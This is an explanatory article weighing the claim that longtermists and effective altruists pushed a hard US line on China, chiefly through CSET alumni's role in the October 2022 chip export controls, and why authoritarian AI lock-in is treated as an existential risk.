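# Longtermism, existential risk from AI and hawkish US policy toward China

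## What is the claimed link between longtermism and a hard line on China?

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Since 2023, critics have linked it to a harder US policy toward China, especially chip controls, the export rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The critics say the link is a fear that an authoritarian state could use advanced AI to rule permanently, which leads people who hold it to want Washington to keep China behind.

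Jacob Davis's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin in May 2023, accused longtermists of quietly pressing the White House for years to take a more aggressive line on China, because they feared what authoritarian regimes would do with advanced AI. Davis also called them "key players" in President Biden's October 2022 decision to place heavy controls on semiconductor exports, which many commentators had attributed to protectionism and ordinary anti-China politics.

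Critics have since shifted the blame to other groups. Davis returned to the subject in Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), which blamed effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (August 2026) blames Silicon Valley's self-interest. It argues that the tech industry uses the China threat to shield itself from regulation, and gives the example of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a widely read essay on beating China to superintelligence and then ran an AI hedge fund. Longtermists, effective altruists and technology executives are overlapping but distinct groups that want different things from China policy.

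### Who believes what

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017, partly because the label "people interested in x-risk reduction" was clumsy. In *'Longtermism'*, MacAskill (2019) distinguishes longtermism, which treats the long-term future as one key priority among several, from strong longtermism, which treats it as *the* key priority. A strong longtermist choosing a China policy would first compare the options' effects a thousand or more years from now, and would use nearer effects only to choose among those that do best on that test. An ordinary longtermist can weigh the far future alongside peace, trade and poverty. Both positions rely on the number of people who may yet live. The Centre for Effective Altruism, in *Longtermism*, estimates that if humanity keeps its present size and lasts a million years, as a typical mammalian species does, future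 people will outnumber the living by ten thousand to one.

Many effective altruists are longtermists, but a large share are not. In the *EA Survey*, a questionnaire for members of the movement, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave top priority only to a longtermist cause, and 13% only to a "neartermist" one, the survey's word for causes such as global poverty. Among less engaged respondents, the figures were 26% for longtermist causes and 31% for neartermist ones. So when Davis changed his target from longtermists to effective altruists, he included many people whose main concern is malaria or factory farming. According to *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*, however, AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes to have gained priority since 2022.

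An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically losing humanity's potential. China enters the argument through the second half of this definition. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts existential risks into four classes. Humanity may go extinct early, stagnate permanently, reach full technological maturity in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it in good shape and later ruin its prospects. People can go on living in the last three cases, at least for a time, so existential risks can include authoritarian lock-in, in which AI makes an authoritarian regime so stable that it could last indefinitely.

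Bostrom also uses a calculation to show why tiny reductions in existential risk matter. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there could be at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length. Lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Anyone who accepts this calculation and counts lock-in as an existential catastrophe will accept serious ordinary harms, such as a trade war, in return for a slight reduction in that risk. But Bostrom offers the priority on existential risk only as a rule of thumb and grants that there are other moral ends.

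Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly equal to people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, many writers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short because AI systems that do AI research could help build better systems, which would do the research better still. This feedback loop is called the "intelligence explosion", and people still dispute whether it would happen, or happen fast.

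AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Many worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend and can no longer be stopped. These researchers need not be longtermists. As MacAskill points out, someone who thinks that the risk of extinction this century is high, and that we can do a lot about it, has enough reason to work on it for the sake of people already alive. A longtermist, in turn, might ignore extinction and try to improve political institutions or people's values. In practice, though, the two groups' concerns overlap considerably. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper on the case for AI risk, many longtermists name AI as the leading source of existential risk this century.

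A China hawk favours confronting or restraining China rather than accommodating it. A person can hold this view because of Taiwan or stolen trade secrets without having any opinion about superintelligence.

It can be hard to say whether a particular person is a longtermist. Davis counted Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, among them. In *Linkpost longtermists are pushing a new cold war with China*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the article, one commenter objected that Schmidt had never expressed the longtermist view. He seemed to regard AI much as he might the nuclear bomb, as dangerous, important and something the United States should build before its competitors. Another commenter thought the label fair because Schmidt had warned publicly about existential risk from AI and his philanthropy had, the commenter said, funded effective altruist organisations. The objector's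 side replied that worrying about AI does not make someone a longtermist, even though most longtermists worry about it.

Their logic was sound, but a third participant was right to find the defence a little convenient. If organisations with longtermist origins keep becoming competitors in the AI race, disowning each of them afterwards is not good enough. Some cases are also clearer than Schmidt's. A commenter in the Linkpost thread thought the label fitted Jason Matheny much better. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Matheny researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was later among the officials whose work led to the chip controls.

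### Three claims that get run together

"Longtermists are behind the hard line on China" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Davis claims that particular people with longtermist aims brought about particular policies. To support this, he needs evidence about careers, meetings, drafts and funding, and some reason to believe that the policies would have been different without those people. The second is harder to establish because the US government had many other motives for restraining China.

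A philosopher might claim instead that longtermist arguments imply a hard line. Whether they do doesn't depend on whether any official has heard of longtermism or whether longtermists wrote the export rules. MacAskill wanted the term to be compatible with any empirical view about how best to improve the long-run future, so longtermism, as a moral view, implies a China policy only when combined with claims about AI, China and what American policy can achieve.

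Another claim is that others borrowed the vocabulary. Transformer reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several ideas caught on in US policy circles: "short timelines" (AGI is close), "fast takeoffs" (it will arrive suddenly) and "decisive strategic advantage" (a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals). Bostrom had given the last of these a chapter in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People can use such terms for purposes that the original users would dislike. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the language of catastrophic risk to argue against the AI safety regulation that many safety researchers want, in an essay that named Chinese global dominance as the single greatest risk of AI.

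Shared wording is weak evidence of influence, because an official who speaks of a "decisive strategic advantage" may have changed his mind after reading Bostrom or may have used the phrase for a policy he already supported. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes something in between. He says that people concerned with AI in 2021 and 2022 first asked how to prevent misuse of advanced AI in general, then focused on China as the authoritarian state that might misuse it or reach AGI first.

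Transformer has a connection to this story. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and RAND, two think tanks that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Its account names the foundation and both think tanks, which counts in its favour.

### Three kinds of hawkish policy

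"Hard line", like "behind", is a vague phrase. One kind of hard-line policy denies China technology, and the chip controls are the main example. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain by cutting off the most advanced chips and making it harder to buy compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models.

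Another kind of policy speeds up AI development in the United States through public money, new data centres or lighter regulation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The milder form is a reluctance to regulate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how talk of an arms race led both parties in Congress to prioritise innovation, although Democrats added that well-designed guardrails could support it. Triolo describes US strategy as having an offensive half, which promotes American companies, and a defensive half, which slows China.

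The remaining kind of hawkishness is refusal to cooperate with China on joint safety research, talks or a treaty. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI rules while sharing a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives attacked him for "schmoozing", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Within days, according to Transformer, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were weighing official talks on AI, led by Bessent. Even this kind of hawkishness therefore comes in degrees, since someone can refuse to write the rules jointly with other countries but still agree to talks.

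People who favour one of these policies often oppose another. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, wanted American AI to move faster with fewer rules, but he also supported selling chips to China. He argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. For him, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants tighter chip controls. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would scale up AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to key chips, and then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies.

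Much of this disagreement comes from different views about AGI. If whoever builds it first gains lasting dominance, then every advanced chip sold to China is a danger. Several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea that it was imminent a distraction, and someone who agrees will see chip sales mainly as a matter of exports and market share. Evidence about one kind of policy therefore does not carry over to the others. Even if Davis is right that longtermists pushed for chip controls, that does not show whether they also wanted deregulation. In California, the funders of the campaign against SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release, warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

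### The argument in five premises

The claim about implication is the one that we can write out and examine. In its full form the argument has five premises:

1. Authoritarian lock-in would be an existential catastrophe, or close to one.
2. A lead in AI could give one country lasting dominance.
3. China might take that lead.
4. Tougher US policy makes this less likely.
5. Such policy does not raise other existential risks by more than it lowers this one.

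The conclusion is that people who want to reduce existential risk should support tougher US policy toward China.

Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay, "Situational Awareness", contains nearly the whole argument linking longtermism to a hard line on China. As Rendall and colleagues restate his case, he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule endure, and he wanted the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead. China, he wrote, "isn't at all out of the game yet". He also argued that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to do extra work on keeping the AI under control. Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength.

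A little notation shows how the premises fit together. Let *h* be how bad authoritarian lock-in is compared with extinction, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (just as bad). Let *L* be the number of percentage points by which a policy lowers the chance of lock-in, and *R* the number by which it raises the chance of catastrophes as bad as extinction, such as loss of control or an all-out nuclear war. The policy reduces the overall danger only if

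*h* × *L* > *R*.

Premise 1 is that *h* is near 1. Premises 2, 3 and 4 together imply that *L* is above zero. If any of those three is false, *L* is zero or less and the argument fails. Premise 5 is that *R* is no larger than *L*. Suppose, for illustration, that lock-in is 80% as bad as extinction and that chip controls cut its probability from 5% to 3%. The gain is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 percentage points. If the same controls raised the chance of loss of control by two points, a longtermist should oppose them, even one who greatly feared a permanent dictatorship.

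"Tougher US policy" in the conclusion could also mean several things, such as chip controls, a crash programme to build AGI or a refusal to talk to Beijing. Each would have a different *L* and a different *R*, so the argument might succeed for one of them and fail for the others.

Only premise 1 draws much on longtermism, and even someone who cares only about people alive today has reason to fear a permanent dictatorship. The other premises are claims about technology and politics, and people who share a moral outlook can disagree about them. One commenter in the Linkpost thread agreed with Davis that CSET had contributed a great deal to the October 2022 controls, and added that whether this was good probably depended on one's view of existential risk from AI. Rendall and colleagues call Aschenbrenner's fear of enduring totalitarianism reasonable but still want the United States to avoid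 provoking a race.

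## Did longtermists shape the 2022 chip export controls?

We can test Davis's account of the October 2022 controls against the rules, the public testimony he cites and what officials have since told reporters. A good part of it holds up. People from CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, worked on the controls from inside the White House. It is much harder to show that concern for the long-term future drove the controls, and the reasons officials have given are mostly about weapons, surveillance and America's military lead.

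### What the rules restricted

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set out the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). From October 2022, anyone sending China certain advanced computing chips, or computers containing them, needed a licence. The Bureau reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them.

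The rules also covered goods bound for supercomputers in China and the equipment that Chinese factories needed to make advanced chips. Americans could not help those factories without a licence, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. The Bureau also extended the foreign direct product rule, which lets the US government control goods made in other countries with American technology.

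The Bureau of Industry and Security deliberately left some gaps in the rules. It would decide case by case whether to allow equipment for factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, and it issued a temporary licence for some work in China on products bound for other countries. It also phased the rules in over two weeks, starting with the equipment restrictions on 7 October.

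The Bureau justified the rule in its background section by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems and refine the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It said China was also using AI surveillance tools on its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". Beijing's policy of merging civilian and military research, called military-civil fusion, made it hard for American exporters to tell which goods would end up in weapons. The Bureau also quoted a US intelligence assessment from April 2021 that China meant to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

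Davis was right that this text links the controls to slowing Chinese AI. The Bureau cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI for uses that run against US interests. But the sentence he thought could have come from a CSET paper is about supercomputers that help China design weapons and analyse battlefields. American officials had worried about that for years, since before CSET opened in 2019. Four of the 28 Chinese organisations that the rule singled out had been on the US trade blacklist since February 2015, because the government believed that people were using their supercomputers for nuclear explosive activities.

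The Bureau's background section doesn't mention superintelligence, loss of control or permanent dictatorship, but this is weak evidence that these concerns played no part. A regulation has to rest on grounds that export law recognises, so an official who privately feared authoritarian lock-in would probably still have written about missiles.

### The commission and its "two generations"

Davis's evidence starts with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to study how AI could strengthen US security. Eric Schmidt chaired it and Jason Matheny was a member. Davis quotes the commission's recommendation that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced microelectronics, and he dates the report to 2019, three years before the controls.

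The date is wrong, because the recommendation comes from the commission's final report, which the commission unveiled in March 2021. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report on how to maintain* covered the report when it came out. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), an account of the controls based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, also reports that the commission recommended export controls to Congress in 2021.

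The two-year error matters because it changes what the report could have caused. According to The Wire China, future members of the Biden administration had instructions to begin work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the transition between the November 2020 election and the January 2021 inauguration. A report from March 2021 cannot have prompted those instructions. The commission's members and staff may well have argued for controls earlier, but its report gave the idea official backing only after the work had started.

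The commission's two-generation goal was also less distinctive than Davis implies, because it repeated a familiar American standard. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rules came out, Sullivan (2022) said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States had long used a "sliding scale" on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. He said this was no longer enough for technologies as foundational as advanced logic and memory chips, in which the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

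Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary who co-chaired the commission with Schmidt, had an ordinary reason for caring about the gap. China might absorb Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips. According to WestExec, a Washington advisory firm, Work said at the unveiling that the United States was "110 miles away" from falling from two generations ahead to perhaps two behind.

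It is doubtful that Schmidt is a longtermist, and people raised this objection when Davis's article came out. Without him, the commission's link to longtermism depends mainly on Matheny, one of its 15 members.

### The people Davis names

To show that longtermism shaped the rules, Davis needs to identify people who held longtermist views, argued for chip controls and were in a position to bring them about. He proposes four besides Schmidt.

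| Person | Link to longtermism | Public case for chip controls | Government post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Future of Humanity Institute alumnus; warned publicly of existential risk | Testimony to the House Budget Committee, September 2020 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2021–22 |
| Saif Khan | Worked at CSET; wrote with Flynn | CSET reports; testimony to the Senate, March 2021 | National Security Council, from April 2021 |
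| Carrick Flynn | Assistant director of the Center for the Governance of AI at the Future of Humanity Institute | CSET brief, February 2020 | None that Davis cites |
| Kevin Wolf | Senior fellow at CSET from February 2022 | Praised the controls to Congress, February 2023 | Assistant secretary of commerce, 2010–17 |

Only Matheny clearly meets all three conditions. He had called the risks from machine intelligence neglected and said it was hard to think of a topic more important than human survival. He led CSET while its researchers were making the case for controls. In September 2020 he urged Congress to adopt multilateral controls on the equipment needed to make advanced chips, and months later he was a senior technology official in the White House. Davis had no document showing that Matheny worked on the October rules, and wrote only that advising on such policies "would have fallen squarely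 within his professional mandate". The Wire China later provided stronger support for Davis's account, naming Matheny among the CSET people who joined the administration and, with Sullivan's backing, began turning their ideas into a plan.

Matheny's later job as head of RAND, which has also received Open Philanthropy money, is weaker evidence. He took the job in the summer of 2022, after Biden had already approved the controls, so RAND's work under him cannot explain where they came from.

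Khan was at least as well placed. He was director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, which coordinates policy across the departments. He had published repeatedly on using semiconductor controls to slow Chinese AI, and he told the Senate in March 2021 that controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips and ensure "that they are used for good". But Davis has no evidence that Khan was a longtermist. Khan worked at a think tank with an effective altruist funder and wrote papers with a longtermist colleague, but neither establishes what he believed about the far future. In the same testimony he called for working with China to build confidence and avoid "races to the bottom". Davis found this paradoxical, but the position is fairly common among people who worry about AI safety, though equally common among arms control specialists who have never heard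 of longtermism.

The case for Flynn's influence has a different gap. He has good longtermist credentials and his brief came early, but Davis cites no government post from which he could have put it into effect. Any influence would have had to come through his readers and co-authors, especially Khan.

Wolf is the weakest evidence that longtermists shaped the controls. He had run export administration at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, and he joined CSET in February 2022, around the time Biden signed off on the controls. Davis says that Wolf's 2023 testimony claimed knowledge of the drafters' motives, but the passage Davis quotes is about procedure, not the drafters' views on existential risk. Wolf said that the Bureau of Industry and Security had avoided one section of export law because it would have had to invite public comments before acting. He didn't need an inside source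 for that, because the Bureau had given much the same explanation in the rule, saying that the need was too urgent for a notice-and-comment period.

The finished rules also went further than the advocacy Davis quotes. Matheny had asked for multilateral controls on equipment. The Bureau imposed unilateral controls on both chips and equipment before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join. The difference is partly timing, because American officials had spent months trying to bring both countries in and succeeded in January 2023. Still, if the administration was simply carrying out CSET's published recommendations, it is unclear why it did not wait for the allies. The CSET alumni may have become bolder once in office, but it is just as possible that their superiors wanted more than the alumni had asked for.

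Davis made a stronger claim in his second article than in his first, although he cited the same kind of evidence in both. In 2023 he concluded that if the policy was not the direct product of longtermists, it at least bore the stamp of their approval. In Jacobin nine months later, he referred readers back to that article and wrote that the controls had given "every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. He based this on the fact that White House officials "ideally situated to dictate" the rules had earlier written in favour of export controls at CSET. That is evidence that the officials could influence the rules and already supported export controls, but it falls well short of evidence that CSET directed anyone.

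### How officials remember it

The Wire China's reporters got closer to the decision than Davis could, and their reporting largely supports his view of CSET's importance. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told them that CSET and the AI commission were the two most influential institutions outside government in thinking through possible policies. Three CSET scholars, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, had written reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. By 2021 all three were in the administration, along with Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission.

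Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy, though Davis did not rank him among CSET's leading advocates of the controls. He had to bring the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments into line. One former Commerce official recalled that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in" and stretched the existing law as far as it would go. These accounts describe a skilled official with a plan, but they are not evidence of his moral philosophy. He later joined Anthropic, an AI company. The Hudson Institute's conference programme *America's AI Challenge* lists him as the company's head of national security. That later job is poor evidence of why he supported a policy in 2021, though critics may find it suggestive.

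The sequence of events matters more than the officials' careers. Work on equipment controls began during the transition. The officials then extended the controls to AI chips themselves and used the foreign direct product rule to stop companies in other countries from selling to China, an extension The Wire China calls critical. By Christmas 2021 the plan was far enough along for Sullivan to ask at a party why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. His instruction on broader economic and technological competition with China was "Go for the jugular", but he wanted these controls to be narrow and told his staff to "use a scalpel".

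Two events then added to the urgency. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded by launching missiles and sending warships around the island. A former official said that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls, but that they were not a response to it.

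The Wire China's use of the word "instructed" implies that somebody senior, whom it doesn't name, had decided before the inauguration that the new administration would work on equipment controls. An incoming team that wanted to restrict China's chip industry would recruit from the few places that had studied how to do it, so CSET may have supplied the expertise for a decision that others had made. Another reading is that CSET put its people into government and they wrote the policy. Both could be partly right, because experts hired to carry out a goal also influence how far it goes.

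The officials' recollections warrant some caution. Many of them spoke anonymously in 2025, after the second Trump administration had begun using the controls as leverage in negotiations. People who had spent years on the policy had reason to stress how carefully they had designed it.

### CSET's money and its politics

Open Philanthropy's support for CSET is not in dispute. A donor may pay for a particular conclusion, or it may pay for research on a subject and let the researchers reach their own. The second kind of funding can matter a great deal to policy even if no researcher shares the donor's values, because it determines which experts exist when a new government looks for them. Davis tried to show that individual officials were longtermists, but he could not do so for most of them. The stronger case for longtermist influence is that philanthropists with longtermist concerns helped to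 build an institution that trained several of the people who worked on the controls, whatever those people believed.

In an interview with Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, 80,000 Hours called CSET possibly the most influential think tank on what AI means for security. 80,000 Hours is a friendly source, as a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, but Allen, who has no such connection to the movement in The Wire China's account, said something similar about the controls.

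CSET's defenders dispute that it is hawkish. Some people who followed its early work recall that it was known for opposing escalation, and that its researchers showed Chinese AI to be less advanced than many in Washington believed. They say the researchers did this partly because they feared that exaggerated estimates would feed an arms race. Toner has written against hawkishness towards China and calls the "AI race" a misleading metaphor. She thinks the original case for controls on chipmaking equipment was sound, because equipment is a true chokepoint, but that policymakers erred when they shifted their focus to the chips themselves.

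This is a fair reply to the charge of warmongering, but it does little to answer the charge of influence, because someone can think that China is behind and still want to keep it there. China's dependence on foreign equipment was both a reason to think its chip industry was weak and the reason that controls could hurt it. McGuire said the thinking at the time was that the United States had found a chokepoint in the supply chain, and that the Trump administration had shown it had the legal tools to exploit it. CSET's critics in the effective altruism movement still consider the controls hawkish, however measured the language around them.

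One motive for the controls would be distinctive of longtermists, or at least of people who fear AI itself. Controls set China back without speeding up AI development in the United States, so they might appeal to someone who wanted America to keep its lead but did not want to hasten AGI. According to one participant in these debates, some supporters of the export work did see this as an advantage. But he offered this as an impression, and it remains hearsay without a memo or an interview to support it.

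Open Philanthropy's interest in chip controls is easier to document for later years. By the summer of 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, with Open Philanthropy funding, had announced an initiative on AI chip export controls in response to people exploiting loopholes to obtain the chips. This funding shows that the foundation came to see the controls as worth defending, but it does not show what the foundation wanted from CSET in 2019.

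### The conventional explanation

Much of the record suggests that the United States would have restricted China's access to chips in some form even if nobody in Washington had ever heard of longtermism.

Concern about the Chinese chip industry goes back at least to the Obama administration. In January 2017, a panel of presidential science advisers urged the United States to defend its dominance of high-end semiconductors, as Fortune reported in *Why China Poses a Threat to the U.S. Semiconductor Market* (2017). The panel's report, PCAST's *Ensuring Long-Term U.S. Leadership in Semiconductors*, warned of Chinese industrial policies backed by more than a hundred billion dollars. Its main remedy differed from Biden's. The advisers wanted to push back against Chinese policies that hold back innovation, but their core finding was that America could meet the threat only by continuing to innovate.

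The policy took shape under Trump. In 2019 his administration put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that requires a licence for American technology. This worked poorly, as suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, until then an obscure provision, to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra himself said that "the shot was fired" with the first Trump administration's actions against Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms firm.

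*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a scholarly comparison with Cold War export controls, places Biden's rules in this line but calls the expansion dramatic. Trump's restrictions had targeted particular companies, while Biden's covered a whole class of technology for a whole country. A theory that explains the Huawei measures therefore doesn't necessarily explain the October 2022 controls.

Sullivan's public statements fill part of the gap. In a September 2022 speech, he presented AI as one part of a broad industrial strategy that also included biotechnology and clean energy. He argued that advances in computing were driving military modernisation. He also said that sanctions had forced Russia's army to use chips from dishwashers, and took this as evidence that export controls could be more than a preventive tool and could harm an adversary and weaken its forces over time. Days after the chip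 rules came out, the White House published a National Security Strategy that, as HSToday reported, called China the only competitor with both the intent to reshape the international order and, increasingly, the power to do it.

Nearly three years later, Sullivan gave his fullest account of the motive on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. He recalled that the original impetus was "don't provide your deep competitor an input for its national security advantage", and that generative AI and large language models later changed how officials thought about that advantage and about which technologies to restrict. Asked about AI more generally, he divided its risks into security, economic, social and existential, and said he concentrated on the first three. The existential questions seemed "too imponderable at the moment", though he insisted that he took them seriously. If Sullivan, who backed the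 controls, was thinking this way in 2021, longtermist arguments did not persuade him, at least not as longtermist arguments.

Sullivan's account is not conclusive. He was defending his own policy after the fact, to an interviewer who had suggested that it looked like an attempt to hold China down. He also said that demonstrations of AI systems had impressed him early in his time as national security adviser, so he was thinking about where the technology might go well before most of Washington. In January 2026, he and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* that many decisions about chip controls depend on whether superintelligence is imminent. *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*, a commentary on their article from the think tank Brookings, suggests that the Biden administration may have had a world of imminent superintelligence in mind when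 it tightened the rules. However, that is a guess about motive based on a later article, which Sullivan wrote after seeing three more years of AI progress.

Paul Triolo gives the AI safety world a larger part. In The Cairo Review, he traces the present export controls on AI largely to two sources, one of which is "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling compute. Researchers concerned with AI risk did much to develop that idea. Their work could have influenced the rules whatever officials privately believed, since an official could choose to control compute simply because chips are easier to count and stop at a border than software is. But the Bureau's 2015 blacklisting of supercomputer operators shows that export officials were already restricting computing power for older reasons. If compute governance did shape the October 2022 controls, its most likely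 contribution was the decision to control AI chips as a category.

### Access, advocacy and cause

The evidence of access is strong, since CSET alumni held posts from which they could shape the controls, and officials confirm that they used those posts to do so. The evidence of advocacy is equally strong because the reports and testimony are public. Most of the pre-2021 material Davis cites was addressed to Congress or published under the writers' own names, although he accused longtermists of "quietly" pressing the White House.

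Some tightening of controls on Chinese chipmaking was very likely even without CSET. Trump had set the precedent and found the legal tool, Biden and his national security adviser both wanted to compete harder, and Republicans in Congress later complained that the rules did not go far enough. CSET more plausibly influenced the 2022 decision to cut China off from advanced AI chips altogether. That decision surprised even close observers of the industry, and it followed from a view about the importance of AI that CSET had done more than most to develop. Without CSET, the administration might have acted later, or might have restricted equipment but not chips. This is an inference from who was involved and what they had written, since no published document records the choice.

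Longtermism probably had some indirect influence on the controls, since Matheny had longtermist concerns and Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for CSET. But nothing on the public record shows that an official chose a stricter rule because of what authoritarian AI might do to future generations.

The most useful evidence would be the White House paper that first proposed adding AI chips to the equipment plan, along with its drafts and the comments on them. These would show who made the proposal and what reasons they gave their superiors in private. If the author wrote about AGI or a permanent loss of freedom, Davis's case would be far stronger. A request from the Pentagon about weapons simulation would weaken it. The transition team's original instruction would be nearly as useful, because it would show whether the CSET alumni brought the idea to Biden's circle or were assigned to work on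 it.

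## Why would authoritarian control of AI count as an existential risk?

Premise 1 of the case for a hard line on China is that *h*, the badness of authoritarian lock-in compared with extinction, is near 1. For *h* to be that high, the regime has to last for most of humanity's future, and the world under it has to be far worse than the one people would otherwise have had.

### Catastrophes that people survive

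Bostrom counts some disasters that leave people alive as existential. When he introduced the term in 2002, he compared them to a life sentence in prison, which can end a person's hopes as surely as death can. He classed both life imprisonment and death as terminal for the individual.

The philosopher Toby Ord follows him in *The Precipice* (2020), which calls a civilisation stuck in a terrible form an "unrecoverable dystopia". One could arise if a small group forced its preferred world on everyone else. The argument depends mostly on the dystopia being unrecoverable. Stalin's Soviet Union was a dystopia for millions of people, but it ended, so by Ord's standard it was not an existential catastrophe.

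In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill worries about "value lock-in", an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. His concern applies to well-meaning governments as well as tyrants, because making today's values permanent would also preserve today's moral mistakes, including those nobody has noticed yet. Anyone who takes this concern as a reason to keep China behind in AI therefore has to worry about lock-in by the United States too.

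Philosophers still disagree about what would be lost. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define such a catastrophe as a loss of potential or of expected value. Suppose a world dictatorship had only a 1% chance of ever reforming itself. Humanity's potential would arguably be intact, since a better future would still be possible, but nearly all of the future's expected value would be gone. Expected value is the more useful measure for the argument about China, because that argument depends on how likely the regime is to end and what would follow it.

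People who accept a broad definition can still disagree about priorities. *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that most ethical views would give priority to preventing extinction, but that it is less clear how much priority to give to disasters that people survive. Since most people alive today would survive a dictatorship, *h* is normally near 1 only if we count the many generations who would live under the regime.

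### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked how long a tyranny could last. He defined totalitarian governments as those that tried to remake human behaviour through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. These governments killed more than 100 million civilians. Caplan wrote that the best thing one can say about them is that the main ones did not last long, and he asked whether that was inherent in such regimes or an accident.

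Caplan concluded that the Nazi and communist regimes fell mostly by accident. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and he thought a less aggressive Hitler would have remained dictator for life. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died. Economic failure didn't bring communism down either, at least in any simple way, since communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good.

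The difference was who held power. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. In 1985 the Soviet leadership, running short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms led to larger and larger changes. In China, Deng Xiaoping won power after Mao's death and let people resume relatively normal lives. Caplan thought that stricter regimes could have prevented much of this by considering only hardliners as leader or, in Mao's case, by killing Deng.

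Successors tended to moderate because they had lost faith in the system. Party officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and the most senior officials were most likely to see it for themselves. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it could no longer borrow ideas from abroad and would fall behind, perhaps so far that foreign powers could remove it at little risk to themselves.

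That dilemma disappears if there are no free countries left. A totalitarian world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. A few totalitarian states that divided the world among themselves, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as secure.
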